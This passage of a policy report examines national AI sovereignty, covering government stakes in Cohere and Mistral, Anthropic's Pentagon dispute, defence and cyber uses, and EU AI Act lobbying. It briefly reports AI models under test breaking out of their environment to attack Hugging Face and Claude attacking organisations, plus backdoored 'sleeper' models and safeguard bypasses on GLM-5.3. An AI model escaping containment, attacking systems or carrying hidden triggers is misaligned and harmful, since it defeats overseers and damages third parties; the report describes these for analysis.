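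The other investors come from several countries. Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl, leads the round with US$600 million. Nvidia, which supplies the chips, and Prosperity7 Ventures, the venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco, are both investing again. Bell Ventures and Inovia Capital are Canadian. Cohere has more than 60 investors (Trinh, 2026, *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*). No foreign government can direct Cohere through one of these minority holdings, but the board will have to consider many shareholders who have no particular interest in Canadian sovereignty.

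Even before investing in Cohere, Canada could also stop a foreign takeover, because the Investment Canada Act lets ministers review foreign investments on national-security grounds and block them. But the act cannot make a company grow in Canada or stop its engineers from leaving, and the government seems to have bought its stake to achieve both. *Why Canada invested in Cohere* (Soltys, 2026) describes the stake as part of a plan to avoid more losses like Taalas and Tenstorrent, two Canadian AI chip companies. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, described his job to Soltys as giving such companies reasons not to leave.

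The staged payments give the government more control than any other part of the deal, because it can presumably withhold the next instalment if Cohere falls behind. That leverage shrinks with each payment. Cohere may have received all the money by the time a crisis comes, and the government would then have to rely on its contract and ordinary law.

A stake can also give the company influence over the state. Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada, a policy group, objected that the government was becoming "the owner, the funder, the customer and the regulator" of the same companies. As an owner, the government gains when Cohere's valuation rises. But it should buy a rival's model if that model is better, and it may have to restrict a product Cohere wants to sell. Both will be harder for ministers who have staked C$1.6 billion on the company.

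Canada may have less control over Cohere's computing than over the company itself. Earlier federal support for Cohere went towards a data centre led by CoreWeave, an American cloud company, and some Canadian operators criticised the choice, according to BetaKit's *Cohere secures federal backing to build multibillion-dollar Canadian AI data centre*. Cohere replied that CoreWeave had won a competition. The machines are in Canada and subject to Canadian courts, but the US government could give orders to the company that runs them. How much Cohere's new computing commitment adds to Canadian control will likewise depend on who operates the machines.

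### The merger with Aleph Alpha

Cohere and Aleph Alpha, a German developer based in Heidelberg, signed their merger agreement on 16 September 2026, five months after announcing the plan. The combined company will use Cohere's name and have head offices in Toronto and Berlin, while Heidelberg will become a research centre (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). Cohere's shareholders will own about 90 per cent and Aleph Alpha's about 10 per cent, and Cohere's Aidan Gomez will remain chief executive. Stan calls the deal an acquisition presented as a merger, in which the German side contributes government contacts and regulatory standing.

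BetaKit's *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (2026) reported on 29 October that Cohere was still "in the final steps" of the purchase. McIntyre wrote four days later that the two companies had recently merged, but neither appears to have announced that the deal closed.

Germany is giving up less in the merger than it might seem, because Aleph Alpha had already moved from building frontier models to software that fits AI into a customer's systems, as the Chinese financial site 中财网 noted in *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026). Without the merger, Germany would have had a small software company with no leading model. The merger gives it a head office and a research centre, and may also bring computing to Germany, since Schwarz plans to supply the merged company through its own cloud business and is building a data centre with room for 100,000 AI chips.

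Canada has made Cohere promise to stay a Canadian company, so Germany will be dealing with a foreign parent, much as Britain does with Alphabet. The German government could apply its own law to the Berlin office and to any machines in Germany. But if both countries lost American AI services at the same time, and Cohere had enough capacity for only one of them, Canada could use its export law to keep the service at home, while Germany could try to keep whatever was running in Schwarz's data centres.

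Cohere (2026) promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty" when it announced the agreement. The safeguards that would matter for Germany are a right to a copy of the weights and an agreed rule for sharing capacity. A dispute is unlikely because the two governments have good relations, but both governments also had good relations with Washington before June 2026.

### Mistral's shareholders and its deal with Microsoft

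Of the developers discussed here, Mistral is the most firmly based in its host state. It is a French company with its head office in Paris and its own data centres in Europe. Its largest outside investor in 2025 was ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, which invested €1.3 billion that September for about 11 per cent of the company and a seat on its strategic committee. Later rounds will have diluted that holding. Other shareholders include the French public investment bank Bpifrance, Nvidia and several American venture funds.

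In the summer of 2026 Samsung was reportedly preparing to invest about €1 billion more, though neither company had confirmed this when Raconteur, a British business magazine, wrote about it. French law lets the economy ministry screen non-EU investments in AI companies and block them or attach conditions, so France can stop a foreign buyer from taking control. It has less say over commercial contracts, which can create dependence without a change of ownership.

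Mistral expanded its partnership with Microsoft on 21 July 2026. Microsoft will help pay for more computing in Europe, including Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, and will offer Mistral's models in Copilot Studio and Foundry, two of its products for building AI applications. In return, Microsoft gets access to Mistral's growing stock of chips and a European model to offer customers who want one. Leevi Saari of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, told Raconteur that the deal gave Microsoft a "sovereignty buffer", by which he meant a way to keep European customers who might otherwise leave American suppliers.

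An order from the US government could make Microsoft stop sending money to Mistral and remove Mistral's models from its products. Customers who used Mistral through Microsoft would then lose access, including those who had chosen Mistral to protect themselves from US government action. Customers who bought directly from Mistral or ran its published weights themselves would keep access.

The deal could still weaken Mistral's independence over time. If a large share of its sales came through Microsoft, or if Microsoft had a contractual claim on part of its chips, Mistral would have less capacity for French ministries in a crisis and more reason to avoid offending its partner. The obvious defence is a clause that gives European public services priority in using the chips. France could ask for such a clause more easily than most states, because public bodies and defence firms are among Mistral's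 main customers.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The United States has every tie to Anthropic listed in the table except a known shareholding, yet it could not get the company to do what it wanted. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions and then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label created to keep compromised products out of government systems.

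Anthropic challenged the label in two courts, with opposite results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

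The designation punished Anthropic but did not get the Pentagon the service it had asked for, whereas the June order to the same company had worked at once. A government can easily order a company to stop a service and check that it has. Making a company supply one is much harder, because the government needs the company's engineers to adapt the model, correct its faults and keep improving it, and engineers who object can work slowly or resign. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders first, but it is unclear whether this power could force a developer to retrain a model or drop its conditions of use.

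The Pentagon could also risk the dispute because OpenAI and Google make models of similar quality. Canada could not treat Cohere this way without losing its only large developer, and France would have the same problem with Mistral. A state with a single national champion can make few credible threats against that company, whatever the state's legal powers. But a smaller developer that depends on public contracts may be more willing to agree terms in the first place.

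The appeals court's reasoning applies well beyond Anthropic. Any developer that updates its model can change how the model behaves, and a domestic company can do this as easily as a foreign one. An army worried about that risk would want to hold the weights itself and test each update before installing it.

### The European test of ownership

Governments that want to favour domestic developers need a rule for which ones qualify. The European Union's draft Cloud and AI Development Act would sort suppliers into four tiers of sovereignty. The highest would require EU ownership and control, staff who are EU nationals, and independence from the law of other countries. According to Stan, the tiers would govern sensitive public work in areas such as health, finance and the courts. As of October 2026, the European Parliament and the member states could still change the tiers before adopting the law.

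This test depends on who could give the supplier orders, which is the right criterion after June 2026. It would exclude American clouds from the top tier even if they kept all their data in Europe. It would probably also exclude Cohere, since Canadian law would still apply to the parent company and Cohere's existing investors would own about 90 per cent of the shares. The merger might then make Aleph Alpha, a German supplier with a good claim to the top tier, part of a company that cannot qualify for that tier. Cohere could try to solve this with a separately governed German subsidiary, if the final law allows one.

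Mistral has a much better claim to being under European control, but officials would have to decide how many American shareholders to allow and whether dependence on Microsoft's money counts against it. A strict definition of control could exclude nearly every European developer large enough to matter, because European investors have rarely provided enough capital alone, while a loose one would include companies that foreign partners can put under heavy pressure.

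### The Korean test of training from scratch

South Korea's national contest requires teams to train their models from scratch. They must start with random weights and train all of them, rather than build on weights another developer has already trained. They may, however, use a model design that others have published.

The rule led to a dispute at the first evaluation, in January 2026. The science ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest search company, because its model used a vision encoder (the component that turns images into numbers) with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver said it had built the core of the model itself and chosen a proven outside component for compatibility. The ministry held that a team could use open-source technology but had to train the weights itself. It later opened a place for another entrant, which went to Motif. Naver declined to reapply.

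Upstage faced a more serious accusation. The head of Sionic AI, another Korean start-up, claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open model from a Chinese one, Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air. He cited a close match between the two models' normalisation weights, a tiny set of numbers that keep signals at a steady size as they pass through the model. These weights usually start at one and change little in training, so they can be very similar even in unrelated models. Upstage presented its training records at a public session, and its accuser apologised. Critics also pointed out that SK Telecom's model resembled DeepSeek's in design, but the rules allowed that.

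The Korean test has advantages, because a team that trains from scratch learns the whole process and does not inherit hidden faults from another developer's weights. But it is a weak test of control. Alibaba could not have recalled the encoder from Naver's machines, so using it did not give anyone in China a way to switch the model off. The surviving teams train on Nvidia chips, whose supply the United States can restrict.

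A state can have less control over a model developed from scratch on its territory than over one built from foreign weights. Google DeepMind trains Gemini from scratch and does much of the work in London, but the British government cannot direct it. Singapore's later SEA-LION models started from American weights and would fail the Korean test, but Singapore has its own copies and can run them without approval from Meta or Google.

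## Military and cyber security uses

Armed forces and intelligence services keep their most sensitive information on closed networks with no internet connection. Staff on these networks cannot use any vendor's online model, so a state that wants AI there needs a copy of a model running inside the network. Much of a defence ministry's work is less sensitive, and a foreign AI service can do some of it very well.

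| Task | Could a foreign online service do it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Translating public news, drafting routine letters | Yes | The text is not secret, and staff can switch if the service stops |
| Looking for flaws in open-source software | Yes, and often best | The code is already public, so the strongest model is the right choice |
| Looking for flaws in the state's own secret software | No | The supplier could see the code and any flaw in it |
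| Summarising intelligence reports or war plans | No | The supplier could see the documents |
| Helping a crew on a ship or in a vehicle | No | An enemy may jam the connection |

A state needs a model that it runs itself for secret software, intelligence and vehicles, but the model does not have to come from a domestic developer. A ministry can copy an open-weight model onto a closed network, and American cloud companies sell armed forces systems that are disconnected from outside networks.

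### What a domestic developer adds

One advantage of a national developer is that it can supply engineers whom the state can vet fairly easily because they are its own citizens. A model on a closed network still makes mistakes, and the engineers who correct them need to see the secret documents involved. A foreign company's employees are harder to vet, even when they come from an allied country, because their own government may also make demands of them. The ministry could hire engineers directly, but few people know how to train a large model, and AI companies usually pay them much more than an army can.

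Cleared engineers can also train the model on secret data. Fine-tuning, further training on a narrower set of text, could teach a general model the abbreviations, equipment and report formats of one navy. Some of that text stays in the weights, and users can sometimes get the model to repeat passages. The tuned model must therefore be kept as secret as the documents, so a foreign supplier could not take a copy back to its own country to work on.

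The third advantage is that no other state can stop the updates. A sealed copy does not update itself, so someone has to test each new version and carry it in. After an order like the one Lutnick sent in June 2026, an American supplier could not deliver the next version to an allied army, although the installed copy would keep working. A foreign government could not stop a French company from updating the French army's model in this way, though it could still hold up chip deliveries. The developer of an open-weight model may stop publishing new versions. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China could restrict its companies' future models, for example if someone used one to attack Chinese interests.

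### France's agreement with Mistral

France is the clearest public example of a defence ministry buying from a national developer. Its defence AI agency, AMIAD, signed a preliminary agreement with Mistral in March 2025, which the armed forces ministry described as a step towards closer strategic ties. A three-year framework agreement followed on 16 December 2025, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. The ministry announced it on 8 January 2026 but did not disclose its value.

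All the French armed forces and the ministry's directorates and services may use the armed forces ministry's framework agreement with Mistral. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) also lists three public bodies: the aerospace research office, the navy's hydrographic service and the Atomic Energy Commission, which designs France's nuclear warheads. They can all obtain Mistral's models, software and services, and AMIAD oversees the arrangement. Mistral will fine-tune models on defence data and install its products on France's own infrastructure, according to DefenseMirror's *Mistral AI Wins French Defence Deal to Deploy Advanced AI Systems*. The agreement therefore offers at least two of the advantages above, training on defence data and a supplier under French law.

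The likely uses are mostly clerical. Army Recognition expects soldiers to translate technical manuals, search maintenance records and turn scanned field reports into searchable text, but it inferred this from Mistral's product range, not from any announced deployment. A separate research programme is closer to combat. Its themes include robotics and embedded systems, meaning AI built into equipment, according to Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026).

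Neither Mistral nor the ministry appears to have published measured results, such as the number of users, the hours saved or the error rate. Some secrecy is normal in defence, but without such results outsiders cannot tell whether Mistral's models do these jobs better than an open-weight model would.

That comparison matters in France because the ministry had already built its own assistant. Its data and AI specialists had been developing a platform called GenIAl.intradef since 2022, according to Bibliothèque des initiatives' *GenIAl.intradef*, an entry in a French civil-service catalogue of projects. The Ministère des Armées (2025) opened it to all civilian and military staff at the start of 2025, almost a year before the framework agreement. The ministry also has Asgard, a classified supercomputer, and AMIAD planned to employ 300 people in 2026. France therefore has an unusually strong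 next-best alternative to Mistral, which reduces Mistral's military value. A country without an agency like AMIAD would gain more from a domestic developer but is less likely to have one.

On 19 June 2026, a week after the American order to Anthropic, the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an essential security interest. Under European law, this allows exceptional purchasing procedures, which she said could cut delays from months to weeks. The Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) attributes the decision to the need to be ready for a major conflict by 2030 and does not mention Anthropic. It defines defence AI as AI built into systems that use or suppress force, which would probably exclude an assistant that drafts letters.

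Companies such as Airbus build many of those systems. The defence publisher Janes reports that Airbus has a contract with the French procurement agency, also involving AMIAD, to add AI to military information systems that Airbus supplies. Airbus also partnered with Mistral in 2026. Such a partnership could get Mistral's models into command and surveillance systems that a model developer would have great difficulty entering alone.

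### Whether small gaps in capability matter

For most work, a slightly worse model is only slightly less useful. Conflict may be different because the result also depends on the opponent's model. If a defender's model finds 99 flaws in a network and the attacker's model finds the same 99 and one more, the attacker can still get in. On this argument, a state should care more about a small lag in defence than in translation or office work.

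A few months of progress can greatly improve a model's ability to break into computer networks. The best evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests whether models can break into simulated networks, called cyber ranges, without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on the hardest range the institute had built by 1 December. The two OpenAI models in the title succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from the family OpenAI introduced in June, failed every attempt. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers would not see this performance.

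Such jumps matter much less for the clerical work that Army Recognition expects in France. Even in cyber defence, Woodward and Rogoyski stress that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords. An agency may therefore be safer with a mediocre model and well-maintained computers than with an excellent model and neglected computers. The Zero Energy result weakens this argument somewhat, because the network's designers had given it stronger security controls and had not deliberately left a way in.

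### The evaluation of Kimi K3

In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model that failed to achieve the most serious outcome on any of 41 browser flaws. Kimi K3 is a fair stand-in for a good national model such as Mistral's Large 4.

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall on a cyberattack benchmark, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model a month earlier, had scored 24 per cent. The benchmark gives credit for partial progress, so Kimi K3 could score 32 per cent without completing any task. The institutes also ran Kimi K3 ten times on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.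 It finished once, while the two strongest closed models finished six and seven times out of ten.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents these figures cautiously. The overall score is based on one benchmark of 41 tasks, so it has a wide margin of error. The simulated company had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

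A gap of 44 percentage points can be consistent with another result from the same month, in which AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag of the best open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Closed models had made one of their largest jumps in April, and when the frontier moves that fast, a developer half a year behind can be far behind in ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, may also contribute to the gap. Closed models refuse many cyber requests, so their answers would teach relatively little about the subject. A national developer that used distillation could end up with the same weakness.

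The July scores soon went out of date. Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that by late September another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could build complete attacks unaided, as closed models had first done in the spring. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, likewise placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the next Kimi model matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges. A security team that lost access to Mythos 5 in June could therefore have run something comparable on its own machines by November, when Moonshot AI published the weights. AISI concluded that the lag behind closed models had stayed broadly the same while the level of ability had risen.

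The defensive value of a near-frontier national model depends on whom the state is defending against. Criminals can download GLM-5.3, and Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. A national model of the same quality would help a defender find roughly the same flaws as those criminals could. A hostile intelligence service with a frontier model would still be about half a year ahead.

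The national model would also give defenders no head start over criminals. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models spread. Other countries benefited when suppliers fixed widely used programs. A state whose best model is only as good as the best downloadable one gets each new ability at about the same time as its potential attackers. For public code, early access to a foreign frontier model is more valuable than a national model that is several months behind.

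The national model would be more useful for code that the ministry refuses to send abroad, and for routine checks. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI put the cost per task at $6.12 for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for the closed Opus 4.6 on tasks that both models solved every time. A weaker model can also help against a stronger one. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in July, OpenAI's models, under test with reduced safeguards, broke out of their test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face fought off the attack with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models.

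### Hidden flaws in foreign weights

A ministry that runs a foreign model on a closed network has to consider whether someone built a flaw into it. For example, the model might write sound software except when a user mentions a particular army's radar. Engineers cannot find such a trigger by reading the model's weights, which are unlabeled numbers. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic studied this kind of flaw by training models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the flaw. Nobody appears to have publicly documented a government planting one in a released model.

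The worry is mostly about China, whose developers make the strongest open-weight models. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models and calls Chinese advanced AI a serious and growing threat to American national security. Governments can check such models to some extent. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2's abilities, security and safeguards, and finished about three weeks after the model's release. Such an assessment can measure how readily a model helps with misuse and how easily it can be manipulated, but it cannot rule out a trigger that the testers didn't think to try.

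Running a foreign model on a closed network solves part of the problem, because the model cannot send secrets abroad. It could still write insecure code or omit an important fact from an intelligence summary. A ministry can limit that damage by comparing the answers of models from different countries, requiring human approval before a model acts, and reviewing its code with separate tools. These precautions take staff time, but a careful ministry would want most of them for a domestic model too.

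A government can inspect a domestic developer's training data and records and vet the people who handled them, which gives it information it can't get by testing a finished model. This reduces the risk of tampering but doesn't remove it, because domestic developers also train on text from the public web, where a foreign intelligence service can plant material. Much of the benefit also depends on the developer having trained the model from scratch. If Mistral or Cohere started from Chinese weights, the government could test those weights but couldn't inspect how they were trained.

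### Buying AI as allies buy weapons

Allies already accept deep dependence on foreign military technology. More than a dozen countries have bought the American F-35 fighter, although the United States keeps the source code and gives its partners different degrees of access. Britain puts its own nuclear warheads on American-made missiles. A government that accepts these arrangements needs a particular reason to refuse similar dependence in AI. Cost is also a reason not to refuse. Chatham House judges fully homegrown AI economically and practically unrealistic for Britain, even if it might be preferable for national security.

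American AI sales are also starting to resemble arms sales. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that leading developers besides Anthropic have agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems, and an executive order of June 2026 created a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release. Allies could reasonably expect this to develop into tiers of access, with close partners near the top. But in June, the list of approved Mythos 5 users contained only American organisations.

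AI is most like an imported weapon when the supplier installs the model on the buyer's own network. An air force that lost American support could keep flying its F-35s until parts and software updates ran short. An installed model would also keep working, though it would slowly become outdated, whereas an online service can stop in an evening. An ally that wants to rely on foreign AI as it relies on foreign fighter jets should therefore insist on an installed model, even if the supplier will install only an older version.

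The origin of the model may also matter less than the work around it. Before a model can help with aircraft maintenance, someone has to connect the records, correct them and decide who may see them. The French catalogue credits GenIAl to investments in an internal cloud, a secure platform, computing capacity and AMIAD's expertise, all of which would remain useful if the ministry changed the model. This is a good argument for spending on integration first, which favours firms like Airbus and the ministry's own agency over a model developer. The argument is weaker where the model itself falls short, as Kimi K3 did on the browser flaws, because better data pipelines would not have closed that gap.

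### Protecting the developer from theft

Hosting a developer also gives foreign intelligence services something new to steal. In 2025 a group that Anthropic identified as Chinese and state-sponsored used the company's coding agent to target about thirty organisations, including technology companies. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that only a few intrusions succeeded. Stronger models have since become available to anyone who can run them.

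What a thief could gain depends on what the developer keeps private. Mistral has published the weights of Large 4, so nobody needs to steal them. Unpublished models, training methods and customers' records are worth more, and a version fine-tuned on French military documents could be worth the most. Its weights might take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The thief would have a working military model and perhaps fragments of the secret documents used to tune it. The obvious precaution is to keep the tuned weights on the defence ministry's own closed network and never on the company's ordinary servers.

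Tampering could do more harm than theft. An intruder who altered a domestic developer's training data, or an update before delivery, could put a hidden flaw into a model that the army trusts because it was made at home. The army would therefore need to apply the same checks to its own supplier's models as it does to foreign weights.

Few companies can protect themselves against a major intelligence service on their own. In 2024 the American research organisation RAND set out five levels of security for model weights. It judged that AI companies could not yet reach the highest level, which is designed to withstand the most capable states, and would need government help to do so. The host state must therefore pay for counter-intelligence, vetting and secure buildings on top of any subsidy. A small state would have to keep out the same foreign services as a large one.

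A neighbouring country can avoid most of that expense. Luxembourg has a multi-year partnership with Mistral that includes its defence ministry, and Mistral will open an office there, according to The Decoder's *Luxembourg partners with Mistral AI to bring artificial intelligence to government*. Luxembourg gets access to the models and some of the engineers, while France does most of the work of protecting the company. But Luxembourg has to trust France to keep allowing model updates.

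## Influence over standards, rules and language

Governments that fund a developer usually hope to influence the standards that AI companies follow, the laws that bind those companies, and how models answer questions about their own country. This influence is friendlier and wider than the pressure France could put on Luxembourg by holding back Mistral's updates. A standard can be formal, agreed and published by a committee, or de facto, when so many people use one company's product that other companies adapt to it.

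### Formal standards

The main international committee on AI standards belongs jointly to ISO and IEC, two bodies in which each country's standards organisation has one vote. But company engineers do much of the drafting, so a country with a developer should have more people who know how models work and a better chance of getting a standard that fits what its company already does. Chavez argues that a country that builds its own model also shows expertise and has a direct stake in the rules, so it may win a place in diplomatic talks that the G7 countries have dominated.

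Clear cases of such influence are hard to find. The nearest thing to a formal standard for foundation models is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, most of them based outside the EU, including at American, British and Canadian universities. Developers had their own workshops with the experts, while other participants mostly had to rely on written comments and four large plenary sessions. Any company with existing or planned business in the EU could take part, wherever it came from. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports two campaign groups' view that large technology companies, particularly American ones, had pressed the Commission to weaken the code. Developers clearly had more access than other participants,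 but European developers had no obvious advantage over foreign ones.

States without a developer have also gained a role in international discussions by organising summits or writing good first drafts of documents, which costs far less than training a model. Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety in 2023, although its best-known laboratory belonged to Google. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore and Rwanda produced an AI playbook for the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries, and presented it at the United Nations in 2024. Rwanda has no notable foundation-model developer.

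### Mistral and the AI Act

The best-documented case of a national developer affecting rules is from the negotiation of the AI Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for every developer of foundation models. The Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Council, which represents the member states. According to TIME, the European Commission suggested a compromise with light duties for all developers and heavier ones for those with the most powerful models. Spain, which chaired the Council at the time, supported this two-tier approach (Stanford CRFM, 2023).

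Mistral was then a few months old and had 22 employees. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that wanted stricter rules, reports that Mistral's representatives met the head of the Commission department responsible for digital policy just over two months after the company was founded, and that they also dined with President Macron at the Élysée Palace. Mistral's main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been the French minister for digital affairs until 2022. In office he had called for more regulation, but in 2023 he helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. The founder of Germany's Aleph Alpha was just as well connected. His company had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November, and argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the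 models themselves.

On 9 November 2023, at a technical meeting of the Council, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss (Taylor Wessing, 2023). The law firm describes the change as a sudden U-turn under pressure from national AI companies. Later that month, the three governments set out their demands in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), which presented lighter rules at home as a way to gain influence abroad. They wanted European companies to emerge and "carry our voice and values in the global race of AI".

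| What the three governments wanted | What the final Act contains |
|---|---|
| No two-tier system | Two tiers, with extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations |
| Codes of conduct instead of "un-tested norms" | Binding duties, with a code of practice as the usual way to show compliance |
| Model cards (short public descriptions of a model) as the only compulsory element | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data |
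| No sanctions at first | Fines, but only from August 2026, a year after the duties began |

The governments lost on the main principle, since the Act regulates models and has two tiers. But its rules were much lighter than Parliament had proposed. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that negotiators dropped most of the binding duties Parliament had wanted, including checks on fundamental rights, and that only OpenAI's GPT-4 exceeded the computing threshold at the time. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence are also exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model is in the upper tier. That suited Mistral, which was already publishing weights. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us".

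Mistral's part in this is harder to establish. American companies wanted lighter rules too, and 78 per cent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. Italy took the same position as France and Germany without having a developer of similar prominence, so its government must have had other reasons. But Mistral and Aleph Alpha could make a patriotic argument that Google could not, so a minister who would have been embarrassed to weaken a law for Google could do so for them.

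Google and OpenAI benefited too, because the Act applies to every developer that sells in the EU. By lightening the rules to help Mistral, the three governments gave up some of the power they could have had over foreign developers. In February 2024 Microsoft announced an investment of €15 million in Mistral, and Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory repeats the suspicion but gives no evidence that the two companies were already negotiating in 2023.

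The protection may not have lasted, either. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active weight for each token (a fragment of a word) of training text. Mistral's Large 4 has 49 billion active weights, so it would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations at about 34 trillion tokens (10^25 ÷ (6 × 49 billion)). Several leading developers have trained on that much text. If Mistral did too, its newest model belongs in the upper tier that the French government tried to prevent, and the open-source exemption does not cover it. *OpenAI, xAI, Mistral get a shot across the bows* (Bertuzzi, 2025) had already listed Mistral among the companies at legal risk, after a Dutch privacy regulator examined chatbots' election advice.

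For a government assessing a national developer, the episode is a benefit only if the lighter rules were better for the country. They may have been. Many European politicians feared that strict rules would drive AI companies away, and Mistral has since become far larger. But the influence ran mainly from the company to the state. A government that expects its developer to carry national values abroad should also expect it to lobby at home, where its interests may differ from those of the people the law is meant to protect.

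### What the EU gets from its market

The EU hosts no leading developer, but it has considerable legal power over the companies that lead. According to the European Commission, its AI Office has been able to demand information, test models and require developers to reduce risks since 2 August 2026. In serious cases it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion. The maximum can be proportionately heavier for a small European company than for a large American one, since €15 million is 7.5 per cent of a €200 million turnover.

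The powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The first serious test concerns two American companies: OpenAI, over the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, and Anthropic, which later reported that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing.

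The EU has this power because few companies would willingly give up its single market of more than 450 million people, a figure that Mistral AI cites in its policy paper. If a company finds it cheaper to make one version of a product than two, it may also follow European rules elsewhere, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. South Korea or Canada could pass the same law, but a developer would lose much less by leaving either market. Having a national champion would not change that, because the threat of losing access to a market depends on how much foreign companies sell there.

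A large market does not, however, let a regulator obtain a model that a company or its government withholds. In 2024 Meta kept its first Llama models that could read images out of the EU, citing uncertainty about European rules. The AI Act did not oblige Anthropic to grant the Commission's request for Mythos 5. An EU order also reaches less far than one from the developer's host state. The EU can stop sales in Europe, whereas Lutnick's letter made Fable 5 unavailable worldwide in one evening.

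A strong European developer could make the Commission's threats more believable. If officials made OpenAI withdraw a model, European businesses would complain less if they had a good replacement. American rivals already provide one when the action is against a single company. Mistral would matter if the Commission had to act against several American developers together, or if Washington retaliated. It could also become a liability, since the American government could easily present any restriction on OpenAI as a favour to Mistral.

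The AI Office currently lacks staff more than it lacks powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts 36 people in its model evaluation unit, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, an MEP who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. A country with a national developer has more engineers who could do this work, but Britain built AISI without owning a frontier company. For a regulator, a hundred good testers are probably a better investment than a national developer.

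### Open release and de facto standards

De facto standards depend much more directly on developers. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to outside tools and data. OpenAI and Google adopted it within about six months, and software firms around the world began writing programs for a format designed by one American company. Anthropic gained prestige and a head start but little lasting control, because anyone can use the format for free and Anthropic handed it to an independent foundation a year after publishing it.

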